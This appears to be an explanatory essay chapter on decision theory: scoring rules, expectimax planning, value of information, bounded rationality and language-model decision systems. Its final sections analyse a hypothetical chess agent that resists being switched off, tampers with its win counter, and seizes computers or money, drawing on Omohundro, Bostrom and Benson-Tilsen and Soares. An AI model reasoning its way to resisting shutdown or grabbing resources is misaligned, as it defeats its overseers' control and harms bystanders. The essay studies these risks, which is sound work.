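In one of his last papers, de Finetti gave up measuring belief with bets and turned to scoring rules, because he now thought that betting belongs to the theory of games. The person naming a price has to think about what the other party knows and wants, but a forecaster who receives a score has no opponent.

The best-known scoring rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 0.7. If she reports 1, she expects 0.30, and if she reports 0.5, she expects 0.25. She expects the lowest score when she reports her actual credence, and statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. Scoring by the absolute difference is not proper, because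 she would then do best to report 1. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if she gave it probability 0.

The sure-loss argument also has a version that uses scores instead of bets. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain gets a total Brier score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 in either case. The agent's credences are therefore less accurate than these in every possible world.

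A simpler check is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives 0.7, on about 20 per cent of those to which she gives 0.2, and likewise for her other forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated but does not show which days are more likely to be wet. A colleague who gives 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest can be just as well calibrated, and is far more useful. The Brier score distinguishes them, at 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the colleague.

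Both methods need many forecasts and a known outcome for each, so they work well for tomorrow's weather but poorly for events that happen once. They also cannot test beliefs about things the agent never observes, such as the heating agent's beliefs about the corner with no thermometer.

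## Computing the action, exactly and approximately

The agent facing the two doors gives the left door a probability of 0.6 of being correct, and a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time would change this to about 0.93 or 0.14. If opening the correct door has a utility of 10 and opening the other has a utility of 0, opening the left door straight away has an expected utility of 6, and opening the right door has an expected utility of 4. The agent can also get the signal first, which lowers its utility by *c*. This action is harder to score because its value depends on what the agent does next.

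### Working backwards

An agent that bought the signal and then opened the left door whatever it showed would get 6 − *c*, so it would have paid for nothing. To benefit, it must let its second action depend on what it observes, so it needs a policy and not just a list of actions. Once it has the signal, it has four policies to choose from:

| If the signal points left | If the signal points right | Expected utility before the price |
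|---|---|---|
| Open left | Open right | 9 |
| Open left | Open left | 6 |
| Open right | Open right | 4 |
| Open right | Open left | 1 |

A longer problem has far too many policies to list, but the agent can still find the best one by starting with its last decision and working backwards. After a signal pointing left, the left door is worth about 9.3 and the right door about 0.7, so the agent would open the left door and the situation is worth 9.3. After a signal pointing right, it would open the right door, which is worth about 8.6. The signal points left with probability 0.58 and right with probability 0.42, so the weighted average of the two values is 9, and buying the signal is worth 9 − *c*.

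Hay expresses the method in two equations. Let *x* be the interaction history so far, *a* an action and *o* the observation that follows it. Then

V(x) = maxₐ V(x, a)

V(x, a) = Σₒ P(o | x, a) × V(x, a, o)

A situation is worth as much as the best available action when it is the agent's turn, and the average over the possible observations when it is the environment's turn. The calculation alternates between these two equations until it reaches complete interaction histories, where the agent infers the probable effects and averages their utilities.

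The calculation can be drawn as a tree that branches at every action and observation, which Hay calls an *expectimax tree*. He notes that every optimal agent is equivalent to one that evaluates this tree, and that optimal agents differ only in how they break ties between actions. In effect, such an agent plans its entire life before its first action, because its policy covers every sequence of observations it might receive.

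### Leaving out the probability of the past

Omohundro's formula for a rational agent looks different. At step *t*, the agent takes the action aₜ with the largest value of

Σ U(o₁, …, o_N) × P(o₁, …, o_N | a₁, …, a_N)

The agent has already received the observations up to step *t*, and the sum covers every possible sequence of later ones. The agent will choose its later actions by the same formula, so it again has to solve the last step first.

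Hay's equations use the probability of the next observation given the past. Omohundro's formula uses the probability of the whole sequence, including the part that has already happened. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, show how these are related:

P(future | past, actions) = P(past and future | actions) / P(past | earlier actions)

The denominator depends only on what happened before the present choice, so it is the same for every action. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order. After a signal pointing left, the undivided scores are 0.54 × 10 = 5.4 for the left door and 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 for the right. Dividing both by 0.58 gives the 9.3 and 0.7 from before, and the left door scores higher with or without the division.

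The shortcut relies on an action having no effect on earlier observations, a condition that Veness and colleagues include in their definition of an environment. If a predictor had instead chosen what to show the agent by forecasting its next action, the probability of the past could differ from one action to another, and leaving out the division could change the answer.

### What information is worth

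Buying the signal at price *c* is worth 9 − *c* and opening the left door at once is worth 6, so the agent should buy the signal if it costs less than 3. At a price of 1, buying is worth 8.

Information of this kind has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.95 for the left door, that door would still have been the more likely one, at about 0.68, after a signal pointing right. The agent would have opened it whatever the signal, so the signal would have been worth nothing.

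The agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop gathering information. Suppose it can buy a second, independent signal. If the first pointed left, the second cannot change its choice. If the first pointed right, a second signal pointing left would return the left door's probability to 0.6, making it the better choice again. In that case, buying the second signal raises the agent's expected utility from about 8.57 to 9, so the signal is worth about 0.43. At a price of 0.3 per signal, the best policy is to buy one, and to buy another only if the first points right.

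Hay's agent gives up some utility to get the signal because the tree includes the better decisions it will make afterwards. The equations contain no separate reward for curiosity. Veness and colleagues make the same point about an agent that is uncertain which environment it is in. It gathers information if knowing more would raise its expected future reward.

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and cares only about the prize never expects to lose by looking at a free signal, since it could always ignore what it saw. But utility can also depend on whether the agent looked. Suppose the signal comes from reading someone's private letters, and the agent's owner deducts 4 from every history in which the agent has read them. At a price of 1, looking is now worth 9 − 1 − 4 = 4, so the agent declines and opens the left door for 6, even though it knows the signal is as accurate as before. It would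 look only if someone paid it more than 1 to do so.

### Keeping to a plan

If the agent recalculates its policy at every step using Hay's equations, it never finds a reason to change the policy, because it already did the same calculation when it worked backwards through the tree. This holds as long as the agent keeps one utility function over complete histories and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

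Some forms of discounting break the first of these conditions. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or wait for a reward of 15 on day 11. It weights each reward by a number that depends on *d*, the number of days until the reward arrives.

| Weight | 10 on day 10, seen from day 0 | 15 on day 11, seen from day 0 | The 10, seen from day 10 | The 15, seen from day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
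| 0.9ᵈ (exponential) | 3.49 | 4.71 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 1/(1 + d) (hyperbolic) | 0.91 | 1.25 | 10 | 7.5 |

On day 0 both agents plan to wait for the larger reward. On day 10 the exponential agent still waits, but the hyperbolic agent takes the smaller reward of 10. For the exponential agent, one more day of delay always multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, so the passage of time changes the weights of both rewards in the same proportion. For the hyperbolic agent, the extra day multiplies the weight by 11/12 when the rewards are far away and by 1/2 when the smaller reward is immediate.

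A hyperbolic agent that foresaw this would pay on day 0 to put the smaller reward out of its own reach. If it had no way to do that, it could work backwards from the preferences it will have on day 10 and conclude that it will take the 10.

The reversal happens because the agent measures delay from the current day, so its utility function in effect changes daily. If the designer fixes the weights to calendar dates, with 1/11 for day 10 and 1/12 for day 11 no matter when the agent calculates, the agent waits for the 15 as planned. Any weights avoid the reversal if they are fixed to dates in this way.

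A planning horizon that moves with the agent can cause the same trouble. For example, a savings account might pay 5 if the agent closes it today and 1 more for each day the agent waits. An agent that counts only the rewards of today and the next two days plans to close the account on the last of those days. But each day the horizon moves forward by a day and the agent postpones closing by a day, so it never collects anything.

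### The cost of the exact calculation

If an agent has two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4 × 4 = 16 complete interaction histories over two steps. The probability of each is a product of two numbers, so the agent needs about 32 operations. In general, Omohundro estimates that a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations, for N steps, S possible observations and A actions.

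| Steps | Complete interaction histories | N × S^N × A^N | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 192 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | About 10 million | About 10³⁰⁸ |

Working backwards takes far less computation than comparing policies one by one, but the number of operations still grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible readings, two heater settings and 24 hourly steps, the heating agent needs about 4 × 10³² operations to plan one day. A computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 13 million years.

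Storing the probabilities is also a problem. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines a robot with beliefs about only 50 independent yes-or-no propositions. These can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot must store a probability for each.

The designer can avoid much of this cost if the problem has the right structure. Suppose the next temperature depends only on the present temperature and the heater, and the utility is a sum of hourly rewards. Two days that reach the same temperature at noon then have the same prospects for the afternoon, however different their mornings were. The agent needs just one value for each temperature at each hour:

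Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here *s* is the present temperature, *s′* is the next one, and R(s, a) is the reward for this hour. The equation is called the *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Planning the day now takes 24 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 4,800 multiplications.

The method requires the agent to know the present state. If part of the state is hidden, as the temperature in the far corner was, the agent has to plan with probabilities for that part, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values. Schwarz reports that even with simplifications like these, the exact calculation is usually infeasible in practice, so designers also approximate.

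### Searching less

The simplest approximation is to stop the search after a few steps. An agent that looks only one step ahead at the two doors will never buy the signal, however cheap it is, because it sees only that opening a door might win a prize and that buying the signal costs something.

To fix this, the agent needs an estimate of how good its position is where the search stops, and it can learn that estimate from experience. If it has bought the signal many times and found the prize nine times in ten, its average for "signal bought, door not yet opened" will be close to 9. A one-step search then gives 9 − 1 = 8 for buying the signal, which is correct.

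Learned estimates go wrong when circumstances change. If the signal's accuracy drops to 60 per cent, it is worth nothing to an agent that already assigns the left door a probability of 0.6. An agent that relies on its old average will keep buying the signal, losing 1 each time, until enough new experience lowers the average.

An agent can also sample possible futures instead of examining them all. Veness and colleagues used this approach to build the scaled-down version of AIXI that learned Pac-Man and simple poker. Their program simulates one future at a time. It picks an action, draws an observation at random from its model of the environment, and repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before. From there it acts at random up to the horizon, then uses the total reward to update a running average for each situation it passed through.

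The program has to divide its simulations between the action that looks best and those it has hardly tried. Once it has tried every action in a situation, it picks the one with the highest value of

average reward, scaled by the range of possible totals + C × √(ln T / Tₐ)

where T is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation, Tₐ is the number that took action *a*, and C is a constant the designer chooses. Suppose C is 0.5 and, out of 100 simulations, one action has a scaled average of 0.6 from 90 tries and another has 0.5 from 10. Their scores are about 0.71 and 0.84, so the program tries the second action next. With enough simulations the averages approach the exact values, and the program can return its best answer so far whenever time runs out.

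The simulations also have to include learning. Veness and colleagues update the simulated agent's history at every step, so its later predictions use what it would have observed by then. Without these updates, the agent would treat the signal as uninformative when planning.

Small samples can be badly misleading. Suppose the agent compares opening the left door with buying the signal for 1 and following it, and simulates each option once. Opening the door yields 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Buying the signal yields 9 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Opening the door is the worse option, but it yields more in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64 per cent of such comparisons. With 100 simulations of each, it would hardly ever have the higher average.

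*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) shows that this problem affects software agents built on language models. It describes a controller that predicts each action's chance of success, cost and risk of a critical error, then picks the action with the highest predicted utility. To get training data, the researchers copied the environment at each decision, tried every permitted action for one turn and let the agent carry on from there. With one random run per action, the resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility. Even accurate predictions of how well each action will do can miss the small differences that determine which is best.

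### How long to think

In *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, Farquhar (2004) studies problems in which the time and resources an agent spends deciding count towards the quality of the result.

In Schwarz's version of the puzzle, an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which is better and then turn that way. An ideal agent should never choose to calculate, because its probabilities already reflect everything that follows from its evidence. Calculating would take time or effort, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

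Real agents do not know everything that follows from their evidence. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic she already accepts, but she doesn't know it. Working it out is like buying the signal, and is worth doing if the improvement she expects in her decision outweighs the time and effort. If the prize behind the doors were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the signal would be worth up to 300, so an agent should generally think harder when more is at stake.

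It should also think harder when the decision is close. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives an example from software testing. A test has failed, either because a recent change broke something or because the test is unreliable. Dismissing the failure wastes two hours of a developer's time if the change was at fault. Undoing the change wastes one hour if it was not. Asking a person to look takes 15 minutes either way. Expected time lost is lowest if the agent dismisses the failure when the probability that the change was at fault is below 0.125, undoes the change when it is above 0.75, and asks in between.

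An estimate of 0.3 when the true figure is 0.5 therefore does no harm, since asking is best at both. An estimate of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.7 leads the agent to undo the change, with an expected loss of 18 minutes instead of 15. Refining the estimate is worthwhile only if it might move the estimate across a threshold.

How long to think is itself a decision, and an agent that calculated the answer exactly would have to decide how long to spend on that calculation. In practice, designers end the regress with a fixed rule that takes little compute. The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* stops intervening once it has picked the same action three times in a row, and this rule improved performance on both test sets.

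### When deliberation pays

If deliberation takes a lot of memory and computing time, a designer may do better to build an agent that does not deliberate. Omohundro considers this choice in the slides *minds making minds* (Self-Aware Systems, 2011), where a rational "shaper" has to pick a system from a class with limited memory and computing time. The shaper picks the system whose actions give the highest expected utility, and the best design changes as the limits relax.

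| Design | How it acts | Where it is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | It always does the same thing | A corridor with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right |
| Stimulus-response | It looks up an action for each observation | An open floor with a reward in the middle, where sensors show which way the middle lies |
| Simple learning | It estimates a few unknown quantities and acts on them | Two levers that pay out at unknown rates |
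| Deliberation | It reasons about a model of its surroundings | Any one of many complicated environments |

Omohundro puts episodic memory, a record of particular past events, between simple learning and deliberation. Meta-reasoning and self-improvement come after deliberation. In meta-reasoning, the agent models and improves some of its own reasoning, and in self-improvement, it can redesign itself completely.

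Deliberation becomes useful when an agent may face too many situations to store a good response to each. Suppose a delivery robot might be sent to work in any of 1,000 buildings. A complete table of responses takes up 1 gigabyte per building, and a floor plan takes up 1 megabyte. A robot with 10 gigabytes of memory could hold tables for only ten buildings, but all 1,000 floor plans would fit in a tenth of its memory. Once it recognises the building it is in, it can work out its routes from that plan, without computing routes for the other 999.

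The advantage disappears if the robot stays in one building for years, because it would meet the same situations repeatedly and could save time by storing its answers. Looking up a stored answer gives the same action as deliberating again, provided that the building does not change.

### Should a limited agent imitate the exact rule?

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that the exact rule is the wrong model for an agent with limited knowledge and computing power. In his account, people *satisfice*, meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than comparing every option. They raise their standard if good options turn up easily and lower it if none turn up.

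Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, makes a similar complaint about artificial agents. He had admired AIXI and hoped to scale it down, but he found that approximations either worked only in narrow domains or could handle only toy problems. He objects that the theory of rationality does not explain how spiders build webs and ants find their way across complex terrain with very few resources, and that it requires an agent to choose its whole policy before it begins to act.

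His alternative includes the cost of deciding in the quantity the agent maximises. In its simplest form, an agent starts with default probabilities for its actions, q₀(a), and changes them to new ones, q(a), that maximise

Σₐ q(a) × EU(a) − α × Σₐ q(a) × ln(q(a) / q₀(a))

The second sum, known as *relative entropy*, measures how far the agent's choice probabilities depart from its defaults, and α sets how heavily that departure is penalised. In the two-door example without a signal, the doors are worth 6 and 4. If the agent's default is to choose either door with equal probability, it opens the left door with probability 0.73 when α is 2 and 0.98 when α is 0.5. As α approaches 0, the agent's behaviour approaches the ordinary rule, so Ortega's framework includes that rule as a limiting case.

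Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in the 1990s, *bounded optimality*, which compares programs instead of actions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would have a higher expected utility in the agent's environment. Suppose the agent must open a door within five seconds and an exact calculation takes eight. A program that attempts the exact calculation gets 0. A program that always buys the signal and opens the door it indicates gets 9 − *c* without calculating anything, so it is the better program even though it resembles the exact rule less.

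Schwarz replies to this kind of criticism that the rule sets a standard for choices and doesn't require agents to calculate. For example, nobody needs to work out the expected utility of humming the national anthem on the way to buy soap. Habits, plans and rules of thumb may be efficient ways to maximise expected utility, and if they are, the theory recommends them.

Satisficing can maximise expected utility. Suppose a buyer looks at houses one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and every viewing costs her 2. If her best offer so far is worth *z*, one more viewing improves it by (100 − z)² / 200 on average, which equals the cost of the viewing when *z* is 80. Her best policy is therefore to buy the first house worth 80 or more, which is satisficing with a calculated standard. Simon could answer that real buyers don't know how the values are distributed,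 so they have to find a workable standard by trial and error.

A designer cannot learn from Schwarz's reply how a limited agent should find good actions. Bounded optimality gives her a definite target, but searching through all possible programs may be harder than the original problem. However, she does this work in advance, and the agent can benefit from it over many decisions. If finding a better program reduces utility by 1,000 units and the program gains 0.5 per decision, the gains make up for that loss after 2,000 decisions.

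### Language models that do the sums

*DeLLMa* (2024) makes a language model follow the steps of decision theory rather than recommend an action directly, as it usually would. The model lists the unknown quantities that matter to the user's goal, forecasts each one, and supplies a utility for each combination of state and action. The system then calculates each action's expected utility and returns the action with the highest. For a farmer choosing a crop, the model might list frost and market prices and give a probability for each possibility.

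*PlanU* (2025) tested DeLLMa on planning problems with toy blocks that sometimes move unpredictably. On short tasks, DeLLMa did better than two common ways of prompting a model to reason step by step, but it got much worse as the number of steps grew. The comparison put DeLLMa at a disadvantage because it is not designed for decisions in several steps. The researchers had to treat each task as a single decision, so DeLLMa could not respond to what happened along the way.

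A designer can also write the utility function herself and ask the model only for estimates. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) does this for utility functions whose expected value can be written as sums and products of expectations, each about one quantity. Without this restriction, multiplying separate estimates can give the wrong answer. Suppose a user wants a film that is both short and funny, and half of the available films are short and half are funny. If the two qualities are independent, a random film satisfies her a quarter of the time, as multiplying the estimates predicts, but if the short films are exactly the funny ones, it satisfies her half the time.

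Vatsa and Eiers leave more of the work to conventional software. They observed that an agent doing a routine job keeps meeting the same few situations, although the wording differs in every conversation. In their main test, the agent helps simulated customers fix their phone service. An AI coding agent wrote rules that reduce each conversation to a few facts, such as the type of problem and the checks still to make. The probabilities come from counting faults in past cases, and the cost of a check is the number of turns it takes the customer. A standard algorithm then finds the policy with the lowest expected cost, which is also the policy with the highest expected utility if utility is defined as negative cost.

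They illustrate the method with eight past customers who could not send picture messages. Six had roaming switched off, four had the phone in airplane mode, four had it restricted to an old type of network, and some had several of these faults. The first two checks take one turn each and the third takes two. Making the checks in order of probability per turn, from highest to lowest (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), takes 21 turns for all eight customers. The other five orders take between 22 and 30.

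When the stored policy determines the next message, the software sends it without calling the language model. The model handles everything else. With this arrangement, a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, went from solving 29 per cent of the tasks to 96 per cent, with 93 per cent fewer calls. The much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 already solved 96 per cent by itself. With the arrangement, it solved two more tasks, and its calls and costs fell by about 98 per cent.

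The optimal order of checks explains little of this improvement. Vatsa and Eiers found that success depended on making every check, in almost any order. Most of the small model's failures came from passing customers to a human before it had tried every check, which the software prevents. Writing the policy into the model's instructions made the model more accurate but no cheaper to run. In a separate test on programming problems, the agent followed only 6.5 per cent of the software's suggestions about when to stop.

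The method's rules correctly identified whether the customer's problem was fixed on 95.7 per cent of turns, but missed about one in eight of the checks that were made. Treating different conversations as the same situation also loses information. Vatsa and Eiers prove that if the expected cost of any given action never differs by more than ε between conversations in the same group, the resulting loss is at most 2ε per decision. If ε is a tenth of a turn, the loss over ten decisions is at most two turns. Language models played the customers, and may be more predictable than real customers. The method helped little with repairing faults in a mathematics program, where most of the work is writing code rather than choosing between known actions.

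Another of their experiments isolates the maximisation step. In a simulated coding task with known probabilities, they asked a language model to estimate the probabilities and gave its estimates to the algorithm. The algorithm then decided as well as it did with the true probabilities. The model did worse when it chose for itself, so it was failing to use estimates that were good enough.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found the same weakness in six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, a college must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 0.09. The models often acted against the probability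 they had just stated. They also changed their probabilities when only the costs changed, which confuses beliefs with goals.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the action that maximised expected utility. The models became much more consistent, including on subjects and wordings that were not in the training examples. The models were not trained to give more accurate probabilities, so a model could become perfectly consistent and still give poor ones.

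Training a model only to choose the right action has the opposite drawback. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the utility a model loses through wrong probabilities from the utility it loses by choosing badly given the right ones. Training on decisions alone improved the models' actions without improving their beliefs to match. The models may have learned to go straight from a problem's description to the answer without calculating expected utility.

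## A chess-playing agent under different utility functions

An agent with a utility function, probabilities and enough computing power will pursue whatever its designer chose to score. Chess is a useful test case because hardly anyone would call winning at chess a dangerous goal. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from September 2007, Omohundro suggested that a chess program's utility might be "the total number of games it wins in that future". The paper behind the talk also counts wins over a whole history of the universe. A history with 40 wins therefore has a utility of 40, however the agent wins them and whatever else happens.

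### Three more wins or a thousand

Suppose the agent controls a robot, and its owner plans to switch the agent off tonight. If the agent complies, it will win three more games before then. If it resists, perhaps by locking the door, it has a 0.2 chance of succeeding, in which case it will win 1,000 more games. If it fails, the owner will switch it off at once and it will win no more games.

EU(comply) = 3

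EU(resist) = 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200

So the agent resists, and would do so at any chance of success above 3/1,000. Its past wins make no difference, because they add the same number to the expected utility of both options.

The utility function contains nothing about survival. The agent resists only because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro (2016) makes this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. In the 2007 talk he goes further and gives any outcome in which the agent dies the lowest possible utility, which is too strong. Here the agent dies tonight if it complies, but it still gets three wins, so it would comply if resistance had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success.

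The obvious remedy is for the designer to deduct a fixed penalty from every history in which the agent resists. The penalty has to exceed 197 to change the agent's choice. If she can deduct it only when resistance fails, because a successful agent is beyond her reach, it has to exceed 197/0.8, or about 246. Both figures depend on the 1,000 wins the agent expects after a successful escape. If it expected 10,000, a penalty on every attempt would have to exceed 1,997. The designer also has to define "resist" broadly enough to cover indirect methods, since an agent that must not lock the door might instead persuade its owner to go on holiday.

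An upper limit on utility helps at first. Let the utility of winning *n* games in total be *n*/(*n* + 1), the function that made the disease-curing agent cautious. A new robot with no wins has an expected utility of 0.75 from complying and about 0.20 from resisting, so it complies, and would resist only if its chance of success were above 75 per cent. But past wins now matter, because the curve flattens as they accumulate. After 100 wins, three more are worth very little, and the robot resists at any chance above about 3.2 per cent, so its owner might test it thoroughly in its first week and learn almost nothing about how it will behave in its second year.

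### Winning only the present game

The designer could instead give the agent a utility of 1 if it wins the game it is now playing and 0 otherwise. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.90 and the owner plans to switch the agent off afterwards. Preparing to resist would take computing time away from the game and lower the chance of winning to 0.88. The agent complies, since nothing after the game affects its utility.

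If the owner reaches for the switch during the game, complying gives the agent an expected utility of 0 and resisting gives it 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it resists. The short-term goal has cut the period in which the agent has a reason to resist from years to perhaps an hour, but the owner may most need to stop it during that hour.

She could give an interrupted game a utility of 0.9. Complying and resisting are then both worth 0.9, because the agent gets 0.9 whether or not its resistance succeeds. If resisting lowers its expected utility even slightly, it complies. But if the agent blunders and its chance of winning falls to 0.3, it would gain 0.6 from an interruption, so it has a reason to provoke its owner into interrupting the game. To avoid both problems, she would have to make the utility of an interrupted game rise and fall with the agent's current chance of winning.

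An agent that maximises the percentage of games it wins, rather than the total, should stop playing if it wins its first game, because any further game would put its perfect record at risk. It would then have no objection to being switched off. If it lost its first game, it would want to keep playing, and would prefer to play beginners. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives his chess robot a utility function that rewards wins against good players. This removes the incentive to seek out beginners, but a robot that maximises its total wins still has the same reason to resist being switched off.

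How the designer measures a win also matters. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers a robot whose utility is the number of victories recorded in an internal register. The robot can increase that number without winning, much as the heating agent could warm its thermometer. If its utility depends on games actually won, it has no reason to alter the register. The designer still has to say what counts as a win, because otherwise the robot could arrange a million games against a program that resigns on the first move.

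### Four instrumental goals

The switch-off calculation is one case of a general argument about *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help to bring about outcomes its utility function scores highly. Omohundro starts from the premise that any activity uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and that having more of these resources usually lets an agent do more of what it was built for. He describes rational agents as devices for converting resources into expected utility, and concludes that almost any such agent will pursue efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

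Efficiency means getting more utility from the same resources. Suppose the chess agent has 100 hours of computing time for study. Spending *x* hours on openings gains it 10√*x* wins a year, and spending *y* hours on endgames gains it 20√*y*. An equal split gives about 212 wins, while the best split, 20 hours on openings and 80 on endgames, gives about 224. At that point, one more hour on either subject would add about 1.1 wins. Omohundro calls this the "resource balance principle" and applies it to everything from the sizes of a body's heart and lungs to which memories an agent should keep. The chess agent would store games that might help it later and discard the rest.

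Self-preservation covers the agent's goals as well as its hardware. If the owner wants to reprogram the robot to spend half its time on draughts, it might win 500 games of chess instead of 1,000. The robot evaluates this plan with its current utility function, which gives no credit for draughts, so the change lowers its utility by 500. But if the alternative is to comply with the switch-off and win only three more games, the change yields 497 more wins, and the robot should accept it. Omohundro allows for such bargains. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds other exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or discard a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter.

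Bostrom also points out that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine, as long as something with the same goals keeps running. For the chess agent, this depends on how many games there are to win. If the only games are 1,000 in a tournament and a copy can play them equally well, switching off the original does not reduce the number of wins. If the supply of opponents is unlimited, two machines win more games than one, so each still has a reason to stay on. Omohundro thinks that even an agent with many copies would usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own goals than of theirs.

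His most alarming examples are about acquiring resources. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so he expects it to break into computers and rob banks. Its utility function gives no weight to the victims, but the robot would still have reason to avoid getting caught, since it can't win games while the police are holding it. For many robots, the best way to get money would be to charge for exhibition matches. On this argument, the robot will want money, but how it gets the money depends on the risks. He says that with a long enough horizon, a chess machine would even want to build a spaceship, since most of the universe's resources are in space.

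He defined creativity as the search for new subgoals that would raise expected utility. He hoped it would lead some agents towards music, love and poetry, but he did not explain how it would do so for a chess agent. His 2013 list replaces creativity with self-improvement, meaning that an agent redesigns itself to make better use of what it has.

Omohundro calls these goals "drives", meaning tendencies that an agent will follow unless its utility function gives it a reason not to. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, stresses that a careful choice of utility function can counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He notes that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. His own version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, says that some instrumental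 goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. "Many" is weaker than Omohundro's "virtually every", and it fits the chess examples better, because the agent with a perfect record had no reason to resist being switched off.

### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the argument into theorems. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action can change the state of its region, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions. For a chess agent, the final state would have to include a record of its wins. The agent follows the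 best strategy available, and it needs no probabilities because it knows exactly what each action will do.

The theorems are about regions the agent doesn't care about. Suppose it can win 100 games with its own computer and 130 if it also uses the computers in the office next door. The condition of the office has no effect on its utility, and using the computers leaves it with at least the resources it started with. Every optimal strategy then takes resources from the office, because any strategy that leaves the office alone wins at most 100 games and one that wins 130 is available.

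The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the office, as long as the gain exceeds the largest difference that the office's condition could make to the agent's utility. Here the gain is 30, so the office is not safe if its condition can change the agent's utility by at most 20. If it can change the agent's utility by 40, the theorem no longer determines what the agent will do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can then spend a unit to change a 0 elsewhere into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010, which is how they like it, and the only other region reads 0000. If a 1 is worth three points in the other region and nothing in theirs, the agent burns all four of their bits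 and their region ends as XXXX. It does the same if a 1 is worth one point in their region and still three in the other. If a 1 is worth three points in their region and one in the other, it burns bits in the other region and turns theirs into 1111. The people lose their 1010 in all three cases, because the agent gains utility either by burning their bits for energy or by changing them to 1s.

The model assumes that the agent has perfect foresight, and real algorithms might never find the strategies that the theorems describe. It also assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Because the agent is outside the universe it acts on, the model has no natural way to represent somebody switching the agent off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent this only crudely, by adding a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions when a region enters a certain state.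 Their theorems therefore support the argument for acquiring resources much more directly than the argument for self-preservation.

They say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. I think the model is most useful for showing where a critic has to disagree. Someone who expects the agent not to touch the office must argue that the computers would be no use to it, that taking them would use more resources than it would gain, or that it cares enough about the office to leave it alone.

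### Would it trade instead?

Several critics have argued that the disadvantages of taking resources outweigh the benefits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Mark Waser, who thinks intelligent systems will tend to become ethical because cooperation is also useful for almost any goal, and J. Storrs Hall, who expects powerful systems to behave well to benefit from trade.

Suppose a chess-playing agent can rent the office computers and win 130 games, or try to seize them and the building's whole power supply. It wins 150 games if the seizure succeeds and none if it fails. To maximise its expected wins, it should rent unless the chance of success is above 130/150, or about 87 per cent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade while it expects to gain more from trade than from force. They worry about an agent so much more powerful than people that its chance of success is close to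 1.

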